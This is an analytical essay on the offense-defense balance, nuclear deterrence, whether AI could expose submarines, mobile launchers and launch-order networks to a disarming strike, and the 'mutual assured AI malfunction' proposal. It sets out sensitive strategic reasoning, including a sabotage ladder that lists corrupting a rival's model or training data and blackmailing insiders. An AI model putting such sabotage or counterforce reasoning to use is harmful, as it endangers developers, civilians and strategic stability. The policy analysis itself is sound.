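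*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* also finds that a greater offensive advantage is not always worse. In its model, two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when the defence has a large advantage. They do worst when the offence has a moderate advantage, because they must arm heavily to deter each other and any war is large. A very large offensive advantage makes war likely, but the wars are shorter and less destructive. This last result would not apply to nuclear weapons, because even a short nuclear war would be very destructive.

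### Jervis's four worlds

A state that arms only to protect itself can still frighten its neighbours, who arm in response and leave it no safer. Scholars call this the security dilemma. In 1978 Jervis argued that its severity depends on whether offence or defence has the advantage, and on whether a state can tell its rival's offensive forces from defensive ones. Together these give four possible worlds:

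| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive forces look alike | The most dangerous world: peaceful states buy the same weapons as aggressors and have reason to strike first. Example: both sides rely on silo missiles with many warheads. | Arms still cause alarm, but each state can protect itself at moderate cost. Example: both sides rely on silo missiles with one warhead each. |
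| They look different | Peaceful states can show what they are, and preparations for an attack give warning, but attacking may still pay. Example: both sides rely on missile submarines that the other can find. | The safest world: a state can protect itself without threatening anyone. Example: both sides rely on missile submarines that nobody can find. |

Jervis thought that most of history resembled the top right-hand box. His submarine examples are out of date, because he considered the submarine missiles of the 1970s too inaccurate to destroy many military targets. The American Trident II missile, in service since 1990, can destroy silos, so having missile submarines no longer shows that a country only wants to retaliate.

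Few weapons are purely defensive. Anti-aircraft missiles can only hit aircraft that come within range, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them, because they protected its advancing army. Governments can sometimes make it easier to tell what a technology is for. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe give the example of long-range missiles and space rockets, which American and Soviet crews launched in much the same way in the early 1960s. By the 1970s, anyone with a satellite could tell them apart, because the missiles were in underground silos, where they would survive an attack, while space agencies kept large liquid-fuelled rockets above ground.

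### Can anyone measure the balance?

Van Evera, a political scientist, suggests measuring the offense-defense balance by the chance that a determined aggressor could conquer a state with similar resources. He adds that conquest is almost never easier than defence, so "offense dominant" means only that attacking is easier than usual. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, compare the cost of the forces an attacker would need to take territory with the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. They are responding to critics who say the balance has no agreed definition and cannot be measured.

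Their ratio addresses the first criticism better than the second. To calculate what an attacker would need, an analyst has to know how the war would go, and governments have often been badly wrong about that. In 1914 most European leaders expected attackers to win quickly, but the war led to four years of trench fighting. In 1939 Britain and France expected the defence to hold, but Germany conquered France in six weeks the following spring. After the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, early studies concluded that a $20,000 missile could now stop a $500,000 tank and that the defence had the advantage again, but later studies cast doubt on this.

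Theorists also disagree about whether a state's weapons can reveal its intentions. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, notes that one school thinks they can, while another considers this a vain hope because aggressors have good reasons to mislead.

The balance between attack and defence may not be a fixed property of a weapon. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, modelled ground invasions and cyberattacks that exploit undiscovered software flaws. In both cases, as the two sides invested more, the advantage went first to the attacker and later to the defender. The intuition for land war is that a small army leaves gaps in a long border that a slightly larger invader can exploit, while a big enough army can guard all of it.

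Suppose a piece of software has 100 hidden flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them separately with equal skill. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, but the attacker needs only one that the defender missed.

| Chance that each side finds any given flaw | Chance that the attacker finds one the defender missed |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% |
| 1% | 63% |
| 50% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 63% |
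| 99.9% | 10% |

If AI makes both attackers and defenders better at finding flaws, it could make software much less safe for a while and then much safer. The journal abstract of *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* suggests that such effects may matter for uses of AI that mainly scale up existing capabilities. The software example assumes that defenders search as hard as attackers and install every repair, which many organisations fail to do.

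### Railways and the rush to attack in 1914

European armies in 1914 consisted largely of reservists. Governments had to call them up and move them to the frontier by rail, on timetables planned years in advance. The army that finished first could attack while its enemy's soldiers were still boarding trains. Germany lay between France and Russia, and it planned to defeat France within weeks, before the slower Russian army could arrive in strength. The plan would fail if Russia got a head start. Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July, and Germany declared war on it two days later. In Paris, General Joffre warned his government that France would lose about 20 kilometres of territory for each day of delay.

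The timetables rested on a belief that attackers would win quickly, as Prussia had in 1866 and 1870. Jervis argues that the powers behaved as if they lived in the most dangerous of his four worlds, although their weapons would have allowed them to live in the safest. If they had understood how much machine guns and trenches helped defenders, they would have hurried to their own defences. Mines, submarines and coastal guns protected warships in harbour, and the British and German fleets, unlike the armies, did not rush to strike first.

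Fearon doubts that the first-mover advantage caused the war by itself. If it had been large enough to rule out every bargain, the powers should have fought as soon as they had the railways and the plans. But they had been at peace for years with much the same technology. Leaders worried about military timing only late in the crisis, and even then they saw political reasons to let the other side move first. Jervis concedes that his theory cannot easily explain why the earlier crises passed without war.

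Fearon's alternative explanation is that the advantage of striking first narrowed the range of bargains both sides would prefer to war, which made other problems harder to solve. If the two sides' combined losses from war equal 0.2 of the value of the prize and striking first makes no difference, the range is 0.2 wide. If striking first raises a side's chance of winning by 0.15, the range shrinks to 0.05, and a small misjudgement of the other side's resolve is enough to put a demand outside it. This explanation fits 1914 better, because German leaders misjudged Russia's resolve.

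### Multiple warheads and the ABM Treaty

Nuclear planners later created a similar problem by putting several warheads on one missile. This made silo missiles more effective in a first strike and also more tempting targets for an enemy's first strike.

The United States began deploying missiles with several separately aimed warheads in 1970, partly so that retaliation would get through Soviet missile defences. One of its earlier submarine missiles already offered a safer way to do this. It scattered three warheads around a single target, which made them harder to intercept but no use for attacking three silos. Aiming each warhead separately made the weapon useful for a first strike as well. START II, a 1993 treaty, would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles, but it never took effect. The United States cut its land-based missiles to one warhead each by 2014.

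Missile defences can also raise the incentive to attack, because they work better after a first strike has destroyed most of the enemy's warheads. Suppose a state has 1,000 warheads and its rival has 100 interceptors, each of which always stops one warhead. If the state launches all its warheads, the interceptors stop only a tenth of them. But if the rival strikes first and destroys 950 of the warheads, the interceptors can stop all 50 that remain.

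This was the main reason for the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two defended sites each, with no more than 100 interceptors per site. Two years later, they cut the limit to one site each. The Soviet Union defended Moscow. The United States briefly defended a missile field in North Dakota, which helped protect its own ability to retaliate without threatening the Soviet Union's. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) lists the treaty among the agreements meant to limit weapons that were making both sides less secure.

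The ABM Treaty limited defences for 30 years but did not end the arms race. A companion agreement froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads, so both sides fitted more warheads to each missile. Russia abandoned START II the day after the United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002.

### Comparing newer weapons with nuclear ones

Survivable forces were not the only thing that helped nuclear deterrence to hold. The effects of the bomb were plain to everyone, a government could usually tell who had attacked it, few states owned the weapons, and those states had years to learn how to live with them. Newer weapons share some of these features:

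| Feature | Cyber weapons | Biological weapons | Mass-produced autonomous drones | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible effects | Weak, because using one reveals the flaw it exploits | Weak, because an outbreak is slow and may look natural | Strong | Weak, because no test reveals a breakthrough to outsiders |
| Attributable attacks | Often slow and uncertain | Often uncertain | Usually clear in open war, less so in a covert raid | Varies with the use |
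| Survivable forces | Poor, because a repair can disable the weapon | Good, because stocks are easy to hide and replace | Good in large numbers | Mixed: models are easy to copy, but data centres cannot move |
| Few owners | No | Few so far | No | Few at the frontier, with others close behind |
| Years to learn | Decades, though methods change quickly | Decades | A few years | Perhaps very few |

A weapon deters best when the other side knows it exists. The Modern War Institute at West Point points out that American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive dust from the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, but some senior officials in Washington still refused to believe it had happened. Air sampling cannot reveal when a rival's AI far surpasses human abilities, and its own developers may recognise this only gradually. Cyber weapons are hard to display because the victim of a demonstration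 learns what to repair. A routine update can also make them worthless, which gives their owner a reason to use them early.

Deterrence by punishment also requires knowing whom to punish. If an attacker sees a one-in-five chance of being identified, a threatened loss of 100 deters it no more than a certain loss of 20. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller notes that cyberattacks and sabotage may stay covert, but that attacks small enough to hide may achieve less. Biological weapons are a worrying exception because a small release can spread.

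The number of owners matters more for some of these weapons than for others. Many states can already buy or build drones, but few could threaten a great power's survival with them. Fearon, in the same collection, expects AI to affect security most seriously by helping individuals and small groups make biological, chemical and perhaps radiological weapons. Threatening to destroy cities does little to deter such groups, because they have no cities to lose. Even when only a few states own a weapon, they may hide it. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then secretly ran an enormous programme to make them.

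Governments had 27 years to learn about nuclear weapons between Hiroshima and the ABM Treaty, and they went through crises over Berlin and Cuba in that time. AI may allow far less. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) warn in the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* that no institution is ready for a century of military science in every decade. They offer this pace as an illustration, not a forecast, but arms-control talks often take years even when the weapons aren't changing.

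Drones rank best in this comparison and cyber weapons worst, but the ranking is a poor guide to which weapons are more dangerous, because most cyberattacks do far less harm than an epidemic would. The list of features also comes from a single case, nuclear deterrence, which has gone well so far, so anything present during the Cold War can look like a cause of the peace.

### Where the nuclear analogy fails for AI

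*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. These works report large differences between the two technologies. Nuclear weapons are one kind of military device and were first built by governments, while AI has uses throughout the economy and private companies lead its development. The bombing of Hiroshima also produced wide agreement about the danger of nuclear weapons, and nothing comparable exists for AI.

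Verification is also harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. Inspectors under a 1987 treaty measured neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz argue that nobody can yet examine an AI system and reach a conclusion about its dangers that all experts would accept. Vaynman and Volpe add that inspecting a country's AI models might reveal military and commercial secrets, whereas inspecting its nuclear power stations reveals little about its army.

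Some researchers propose monitoring the advanced chips that AI needs, much as inspectors monitor uranium. Several works in Hatz's review describe this as promising, but chips give off no radiation for inspectors to detect, and once a trained model leaks, anyone with enough computing power can run it.

Hatz still defends the comparison because failures can be instructive. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union rejected it, apparently because it seemed designed to preserve the American lead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came only after each superpower could destroy the other. An AI agreement that locks in one country's lead may fail for the same reason. The defence is reasonable, but the review selected works that drew recommendations from nuclear history, so it was likely to include scholars who considered the comparison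 worthwhile.

The bargaining condition suggests another difference between nuclear weapons and AI. Nuclear weapons made peace easier mainly by making war so destructive that almost nothing a state could win would be worth it. AI is more likely to change each side's chances of winning, by making other weapons faster, more accurate or better coordinated, and it could do this without making war much more destructive. In that respect, AI may be more like the railways of 1914 than nuclear weapons.

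### How new technology could favour peace

Better monitoring can remove a reason to attack. In 1961 American satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles, when many Americans had feared that it was far ahead. Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter of the Kreps and colleagues collection that advanced AI could similarly help rivals understand each other's intentions. They could use it to simulate how each would interpret a blockade or a troop movement, and if their forecasts roughly agreed, they would be less likely to misread each other. She thinks the uncertain period before such systems arrive is the most dangerous, so faster progress might be safer if rivals can observe it.

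Her argument assumes that openness without showing that it is likely. She acknowledges that a state hoping for a temporary lead may prefer secrecy, and that leaders could trust a flawed simulation too much. Monitoring also has military uses, since satellite images that reassure one government about a missile field can help another target it.

New technology could also lower the incentive to attack by making defence cheaper. Pruet and colleagues expect better batteries to produce more capable drones that are cheap enough to lose, which would help a state stop an invasion from succeeding. A small country that could sink an invasion fleet with thousands of these drones would not need to threaten punishment to deter an attack. The evidence so far is mixed. Fearon notes that drones helped Ukraine slow Russia's advance but also helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh.

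Cyber threats might discourage attacks by making complicated plans less reliable. Suppose a disarming strike has 100 steps, all of which must succeed. If each step has a 99.9 per cent chance of success, the plan has about a 90 per cent chance of working. If fear of hacked sensors and corrupted data leads the attacker to lower the estimate for each step to 99 per cent, the estimate for the whole plan falls to 37 per cent. Retaliation is much less demanding. If ten missiles each have an even chance of working, there is a 99.9 per cent chance that at least one works, provided that they do not share a fault.

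The Modern War Institute agrees that widespread uncertainty could weaken the temptation to strike first, but warns that it could also encourage arms races and more aggressive spying. Uncertainty could also increase the incentive to attack, because a government that doubts whether its own launch orders will get through may decide to use its weapons while it still can.

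## Whether AI could make nuclear arsenals vulnerable

A rival could take away a state's ability to retaliate by destroying its weapons, shooting down the missiles that survive, or blocking the order to fire. AI might help with all three. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, considered each method and concluded that deterrence would probably survive unless AI advanced too fast for states to adapt. Others argue that AI could make military hardware so cheap that a country with a large lead could combine all three methods before its rival could respond.

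### Finding submarines

Radar hardly penetrates seawater, so navies search for submarines mainly by sound, and only low-frequency sound travels far. Missile submarines are very quiet, and shipping is making the oceans noisier. Nuclear-powered submarines have collided because neither crew noticed the other.

AI could help find submarines by combining signals that reveal little separately: faint sounds, the disturbance a steel hull causes in the local magnetic field, and the slight wake a submarine leaves on the surface, which radar satellites might detect. But better software cannot remove the physical limits of the sensors. The blogger pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, argues that AI could make a disarming strike possible but acknowledges several of these limits. A submarine's magnetic signal falls with the cube of distance, so at twice the distance it is only an eighth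 as strong. A very sensitive Chinese detector from 2017 had a range of about 6 kilometres, and it would take more than three million of them to cover the world's oceans. Lasers on satellites can find submarines down to about 200 metres, but not through cloud.

Russia and China keep their missile submarines in "bastions", waters near their own coasts that their navies can defend. The United States could therefore concentrate its search on a few areas, but Russian or Chinese ships and aircraft would try to stop it. American submarines spread out across the Atlantic and Pacific, so China would have to search much more water but would face less opposition.

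The attacker also has to keep track of a submarine until a weapon arrives. By pimpale's estimate, a one-megaton nuclear depth charge destroys a modern submarine within 2.25 miles. The area where the submarine could be grows with the square of the time since it was last sighted. If the submarine moves at 5 knots, the attacker would need at least 7 of these weapons to cover that area after one hour, 59 after three hours and about 940 after twelve, which is more than China's entire stockpile of about 620 warheads.

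States can make their submarines even harder to find by jamming sensors, playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, and using their own sensor networks to detect anything that follows their submarines. Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, reports a colleague's suggestion that if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the three largest nuclear powers could move them to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Qinghai Lake, where no enemy navy could follow. The analyst Tom Stefanick, whose work both sides of this debate cite, expects that over the next 20 years new technology will help submarines hide more than it helps others find them.

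### Finding mobile launchers

Mobile launchers are easier to find because they are large trucks on roads. American satellites already collect more images than analysts can examine, and AI sorts images well. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so photographs of them are available for training the AI. Winter-Levy explains that in most public models of an attack on mobile launchers, the attacker bombards the whole area where a launcher might be, so a smaller search area means fewer warheads are needed.

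Radar satellites can see trucks at night and through cloud, but they pass over a given region only about once every 30 minutes. Crews can shelter during a pass and drive between passes. A large enough network of satellites would leave no gaps. The United States plans to launch the first satellites of such a network in 2028.

The first countermeasures are cheap. Crews can drive their launchers through tunnels of metal mesh fine enough to block radar, with cloth on top to block cameras, and Pimpale thinks a government could put these up within months. It could also build decoy launchers. An attacker might then use satellites that detect engine exhaust, in which case the defender would need sealed tunnels or electric trucks. By then the system would resemble the network of fixed shelters that the United States considered for its MX missile and abandoned as too expensive.

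In peacetime, Russia and China keep most of their launchers in garrisons whose locations are well known. A surprise attack could destroy them there without tracking them, whether or not the attacker had AI. Dispersing the launchers would protect them more than tunnels would, but a rival might take the move as preparation for war.

### Why more data may not be enough

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that no computer can be relied on to dispel the fog of war. One reason, according to *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin 2025), a review of the book, is that some of the data will be false, because sensors fail and enemies plant misleading evidence. An analyst needs a theory of which data to ignore, and more data of the same doubtful quality cannot supply one.

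The second reason is that the possible explanations of what a network detects can multiply too fast for any computer to check them all before the launchers move. Suppose the network detects 50 objects, each of which could be a real launcher or a decoy. There are about a million billion combinations, and a computer that checks a billion a second would need 13 days. With 60 objects, it would need 36 years.

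Lin points out that this result applies to the worst case. If each object can be judged separately, 60 objects require only 60 checks, and an approximate answer often takes much less work than an exact one. The result therefore does not prove that finding an arsenal is impossible. An attacker might still be unwilling to rely on shortcuts, since a defender will try to create situations that make them fail.

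Defenders can use AI for deception too. Geist calls such systems "fog-of-war machines". Insight Turkey lists faked signals, radar deception and AI-generated forgeries among their methods. Lin adds that a defender knows its own forces better than the attacker does and can test its tricks against a simulated attack.

*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn 2018) describes a workshop that divided on this question. A group made up mostly of nuclear specialists thought AI could learn to track launchers. A group that included a leading AI researcher disagreed, because an enemy can fool most machine-learning systems by manipulating their input data.

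Fearon points out that if a commander chooses the route of a submarine or truck by tossing a coin in private, no AI, however intelligent, can know the route in advance. Sensors might still find the submarine or truck once it moves.

### Intercepting the missiles that survive

A missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China. In space, a light decoy follows the same path as a heavy warhead because there is no air to slow it down. Defenders can tell the two apart during re-entry, but that leaves less than 30 seconds to intercept the warhead.

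The United States has 44 interceptors, in Alaska and California, meant to stop long-range missiles in space. Each has about a 55 per cent chance of destroying a warhead. Firing four at each warhead raises the chance to 96 per cent, but 44 interceptors are then enough for only 11 warheads. The chance of stopping all 11 is about 63 per cent. A single surviving submarine could carry many more than 11 warheads.

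Golden Dome, the national missile shield that President Trump announced in 2025, is supposed to add interceptors in orbit. These would hit a missile in its first few minutes of flight, while its engine is burning and before it releases warheads or decoys. The government said the shield would take about three years to build. It is still in development, and pimpale notes that the planned number of interceptors is not public. Winter-Levy estimates that a system that might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's, would cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years.

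Interceptors in low orbit move constantly, so most would be too far away when a missile took off. The online essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that reliably destroying one North Korean Hwasong-18 would take more than 1,600 interceptors. Destroying 16 missiles fired by a submarine from one place in quick succession would take about 16 times as many, even if those missiles were no harder to hit.

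AI could help predict trajectories, tell warheads from decoys and design lighter interceptors. But it would have to learn from an enemy's missile tests what decoys look like, and the enemy could stage those tests to mislead it.

Hypersonic glide vehicles pose another problem. Ordinary rockets carry them up, then they glide through the upper atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound, changing course. They fly too low for distant ground radars to detect, so the United States is developing satellites to track them and a ship-based missile to intercept them. But they are so heavy that Russia's largest missile can carry only three, compared with 16 ordinary warheads, so a surviving force would probably contain few of them.

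Even a perfect missile shield would not stop smuggled bombs. Fearon thinks a government could bring them in much as traffickers bring in drugs. This would create other dangers, since guards might find a bomb in peacetime or its owners might lose control of it.

### Cutting off the launch order

The American nuclear command, control and communications system (NC3) consists of more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, and AI would do little to help an attacker destroy them because the difficulty is in reaching them rather than finding them. AI could help far more with cyberattacks, since a computer can do nearly all the work of searching software for flaws.

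Submarines are the hardest forces to reach with an order. The United States contacts them by very-low-frequency radio, which penetrates only tens of metres of water. Its land transmitters are large, fixed targets. The backup aircraft transmit with about a ninth as much power, so an enemy could jam their signals more easily. The aircraft stopped flying around the clock in 1991, so a surprise attack might catch them on the ground.

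An attacker could also try to hide the attack by corrupting warning data, but would have to fool two different kinds of sensor. After the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, the Pentagon called for confirmation from sources that work on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared satellites, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice* (2026).

Winter-Levy sees three further obstacles. Governments protect these networks better than almost any others. An intruder would have to stay undetected for a long time, and discovery could look like the start of a nuclear attack. The attacker also could not test its software on the real target. He thinks a cyberattack would be more useful for gaining time to hunt submarines and launchers than for preventing retaliation. Even a long loss of communications might not prevent a response, because British submarine commanders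 carry a letter from the prime minister that may order them to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed.

Fearon expects states to protect their launch orders by isolating the computers that handle them from other networks (air-gapping) and by combining strong encryption with printed tables of random codes. He wrote in 2025 that he would be surprised if there were no way to make the links that carry these orders impenetrable. Whether he is right depends on how well these protections would withstand attacks that use AI.

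The printed codes are the strongest of these protections. If each code is random, secret, as long as the message and used only once, no amount of computing can break it. Ordinary encryption is less certain because it relies on mathematical problems being hard to solve, and AI might find shortcuts. An attacker who broke it might read or forge orders, but would still need jamming or sabotage to stop genuine ones.

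Software may be a weaker point than encryption. Much of the software in command systems is old, and pimpale thinks it almost certainly contains the kind of flaws that AI already helps people find elsewhere. But an attacker could not search an air-gapped system freely, because its owner might notice the attempt and repair the flaw. Governments could also use AI to test their own systems, with full access to the code and as many attempts as they liked. A government that inspects its nuclear software only every few years could still fall behind attackers.

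Air gaps are not complete protection. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian centrifuges, got into computers that had no internet connection. Submarines and mobile launchers also depend on radio, as Fearon acknowledges. His broader conclusion is still sound, since an attacker would need to disrupt many different links at once and keep them disrupted. But that conclusion depends more on having several independent ways to send an order, and on crews who can act without an order, than on any single link being impenetrable.

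### The argument from falling costs

Much of the technology for a disarming strike already exists, but no country has enough of it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) argues that by the mid-2030s, AI-assisted research could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold. The argument, which pimpale sets out at length, runs as follows:

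1. AI takes over most of the design, programming and engineering work, so sensors, missiles and interceptors become far cheaper.
2. A country with a clear lead in AI builds them in huge numbers within two to five years.
3. It attacks without warning in peacetime, when most of its rival's weapons are in known places and only a few submarines are at sea.
4. Missiles from submarines near the coast arrive in under ten minutes, before leaders can understand the warning and order retaliation.
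5. Missile defences stop the few dozen missiles that escape.
6. The rival has weaker AI and cannot build countermeasures fast enough.

The savings in the first step depend on how much of the cost is intellectual work. By pimpale's figures, an American interceptor costs $70 million today and might cost $3 million with advanced AI. But each one sits in a silo that costs $21 million, mostly for manual labour and materials, which AI would do little to reduce. The combined cost would therefore fall from $91 million to $24 million, less than a factor of four. Putting several interceptors in each silo would lower the cost per interceptor further.

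The cost estimate for interceptors in orbit is also sensitive to its assumptions. pimpale suggests that 100,000 of them would cost about $20 billion, half for manufacturing and half for launch, assuming launch costs of $100 per kilogram. At the current price of about $1,600 per kilogram, launch alone would cost $160 billion, which a country that spends over $800 billion a year on defence could still afford.

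The third step needs many warheads. In 2006 Lieber and Press calculated that the United States would need about 2,890 to destroy Russia's fixed nuclear targets. It now deploys about 1,770, so it would have to load more than 1,100 more without Russia noticing. Better accuracy could reduce the number needed. It could also allow smaller warheads, because a missile that lands within 15 metres of a silo needs a much smaller explosion than one that lands 50 metres away. pimpale thinks this could lower civilian deaths from millions to tens of thousands, which might make leaders more willing to attack.

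The third and fifth steps also conflict. The attack depends on surprise, but nobody can hide 100,000 interceptors. A rival that saw them going up would have years to disperse its launchers, send more submarines to sea and adopt a higher state of alert. pimpale recognises that missile defence is hard to build in secret, and relies on the leader developing new weapons faster than its rival can adapt. In that case the plan is no longer a surprise attack on an unprepared enemy, and is much less likely to succeed.

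### Whether countermeasures arrive in time

Both sides expect states to respond, but they disagree about whether the response will come soon enough and stay cheaper than the threat. The times below are mostly guesses by pimpale, who assumes that AI speeds up the attacker's work.

| Threat | Time to build it | Countermeasure | Time to adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network for tracking submarines | 2–4 years | New, harder-to-find submarines | 5–7 years or more |
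| Satellites that watch roads constantly | A few years, with American launches from 2028 | Mesh tunnels and decoy launchers | Months |
| Layered missile defence | 3–5 years | More warheads and decoys, or delivery without missiles | Probably months to years |
| Cyberattack on launch orders | Unknown, perhaps short | Repairs, buried cables and printed codes | Days to years |

Submarines seem most vulnerable, because a new class of submarine takes longer to build than the sensors that might find it. Decoys, noise and different patrol routes could offer some protection in the meantime. The other threats mostly take longer to build than to counter, though a government has to notice a threat before it can react. Winter-Levy warns that better AI analysis of data a country already collects would leave no visible sign, unlike sensors across an ocean or interceptors in orbit. A rival might not know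 that its launchers had become easier to find.

The cost of missile defence depends heavily on decoys. Suppose an attacker wants to be at least 95 per cent sure of stopping all 100 of a rival's warheads with interceptors that each succeed 55 per cent of the time. It must fire ten interceptors at each warhead, and the 1,000 interceptors would cost $70 billion at today's price. If AI cut the price to a tenth, the same defence would cost $7 billion. But if the rival added nine convincing decoys for each warhead, the attacker would need 10,000 interceptors and the cost would return to $70 billion.

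A country with better AI might learn to spot the decoys, which would make the saving real, so the size and duration of its lead matter more than how capable its AI is. pimpale puts the current American lead over China at about seven months, much shorter than any of the hardware building times in the table. The lead could grow if governments kept their AI research secret, or if AI began to speed up its own development. Past arms races tended to become equally expensive for both sides, which gave them a reason to agree on limits. With a large gap in AI, the race could instead become cheaper each year for the leader and more expensive for its rival.

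*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes a position between the two sides. It assumes that a leading country might use superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, to advance its weapons by decades, but it still considers that country unlikely to find and destroy every enemy nuclear weapon. It expects a nuclear arsenal to give its owner time to strengthen the arsenal further, which works only if the owner has advanced AI of its own. On that reasoning, China could probably protect its deterrent. Russia would be in more danger despite its large arsenal, because it has very little AI industry, and the smaller nuclear powers would be the easiest to disarm.

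The ranking seems right for disarming strikes. The essay also predicts that countries such as Russia will lose their independence through economic decline, but the evidence for that is weaker. The Soviet Union fell apart under economic and political pressure, yet Russia kept its nuclear weapons and no other state has tried to conquer it since. The combined economy of the United States and South Korea is about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the two countries still have little influence over what North Korea does.

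Fearon's strongest reason for doubting a disarming strike is that nobody can rehearse one. This argument does not depend on any particular countermeasure. An AI might report a 99 per cent chance of success, but a president would have no good way to check the figure. Fearon accepts that his case fails if AI can do anything imaginable, such as control an enemy's generals, but he replies that nuclear weapons would then be among the lesser worries.

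### What partial vulnerability would do

The lack of any realistic test leaves an attacker uncertain, which discourages an attack. But the intended victim cannot test whether its rival's AI has found its submarines either, so it finds the fear of an attack hard to dismiss. Geist and Lohn argue that a tracking system can be destabilising merely because others believe it works. They add that a system that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that does, perhaps because its target still has time to act.

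One likely response is to build larger arsenals. A state that wants 100 warheads to survive an attack needs 200 if it expects half to survive, and 1,000 if it expects only a tenth to survive. Its rivals might respond by enlarging their own arsenals, whether or not AI had actually made any arsenal more vulnerable. Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) observes that the United States, China and Russia are already upgrading their arsenals to close what they see as gaps in deterrence.

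New missiles and submarines take years to build, but a government can change its launch procedures almost at once. One option is launch on warning, which means firing missiles when sensors report an attack, before the enemy's warheads land. It protects silo-based missiles without new hardware. A Chinese military text already allows for it, and Russia's 2024 nuclear policy refers to reliable information about a massive air or missile attack. But launch on warning removes the safeguard of waiting for an actual explosion, and much of the time that officers used to catch earlier false alarms.

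A government that fears for its communications may also give more commanders the authority to fire. That makes an attack on its leaders less useful, but it means more people could start a war by mistake. If each commander had a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of firing by mistake, the annual risk from 100 independent commanders would be about 1 per cent. Winter-Levy points to smaller changes with similar risks, such as driving mobile launchers faster or cutting radio contact to avoid detection. These steps are all quicker than building a new submarine, so a frightened government would probably take them first.

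## Whether states would attack to stop a rival's lead in AI

A government that fears for its nuclear forces can hide them better or prepare to launch them sooner. It could also try to stop its rival's AI programme before the programme produces anything dangerous. The argument that a state might do this has four premises:

1. A large enough lead in AI could give one state a decisive advantage, the power to impose its will on all the others.
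2. A rival would recognise this while it could still act.
3. Sabotage or military strikes would stop the leader, or delay it long enough to matter.
4. Attacking would look cheaper to the rival than waiting.

Most writers on the subject imagine that the United States is ahead and that China considers attacking, though the logic works with the roles reversed. Russia may have an even stronger motive than China, according to Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, because it has little hope of keeping up in AI. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

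### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the best-known version of the argument in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that a rival that built superintelligence could dominate everyone else if it kept control of it, and would put everyone in danger if it lost control. They therefore expect states to sabotage any project that looks like a bid for dominance. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) and think it already exists, because the leading AI powers can all sabotage one another.

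A state could choose from a ladder of increasingly severe attacks:

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, hacking their phones |
| Covert sabotage | Corrupting a model or its training data, making chips fail more often, blackmailing insiders |
| Open cyberattack | Disabling a data centre's cooling or power, deleting code |
| Physical attack | Striking data centres or the power stations that supply them |
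| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres at once, threatening targets unrelated to AI |

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the lower steps to be enough in most cases. The results of training a model are somewhat unpredictable even without interference, so developers might blame a disappointing model on bad luck.

The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other. Both standoffs depend on each side staying vulnerable. The superpowers limited their missile defences in the ABM Treaty, and Hendrycks and colleagues want similar understandings not to fortify data centres. They also propose building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

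The comparison with nuclear deterrence has an important weakness, because under MAIM states threaten to attack in response to research rather than to retaliate for an attack that everyone can see. A state that carried out the threat would be striking first, in peacetime, possibly against a country with nuclear weapons. Losing an AI project is also far less terrible than losing cities, so a government might gamble that its project would survive.

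The threat of sabotage in return may not deter a state that is behind in AI from sabotaging the leader. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller says that such a state might gladly accept damage to its own AI program in exchange for a greater loss to the leader's. He cites the commentary on MAIM by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*.

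Other critics responded within weeks of the proposal. Peter Wildeford and Delaney argued that mutual sabotage probably wouldn't work, while David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute examined how MAIM would have to change to meet the conditions for deterrence. The main disputes are about whether states could detect a dangerous project, whether sabotage would work against dispersed computing, and where the red lines are.

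### Whether a lead would be decisive, and whether a rival would know

Once AI systems do most AI research, a project a few months ahead could improve faster than its rivals and extend its lead to the equivalent of years. Its government might then have new weapons and a much larger economy before anyone else could respond.

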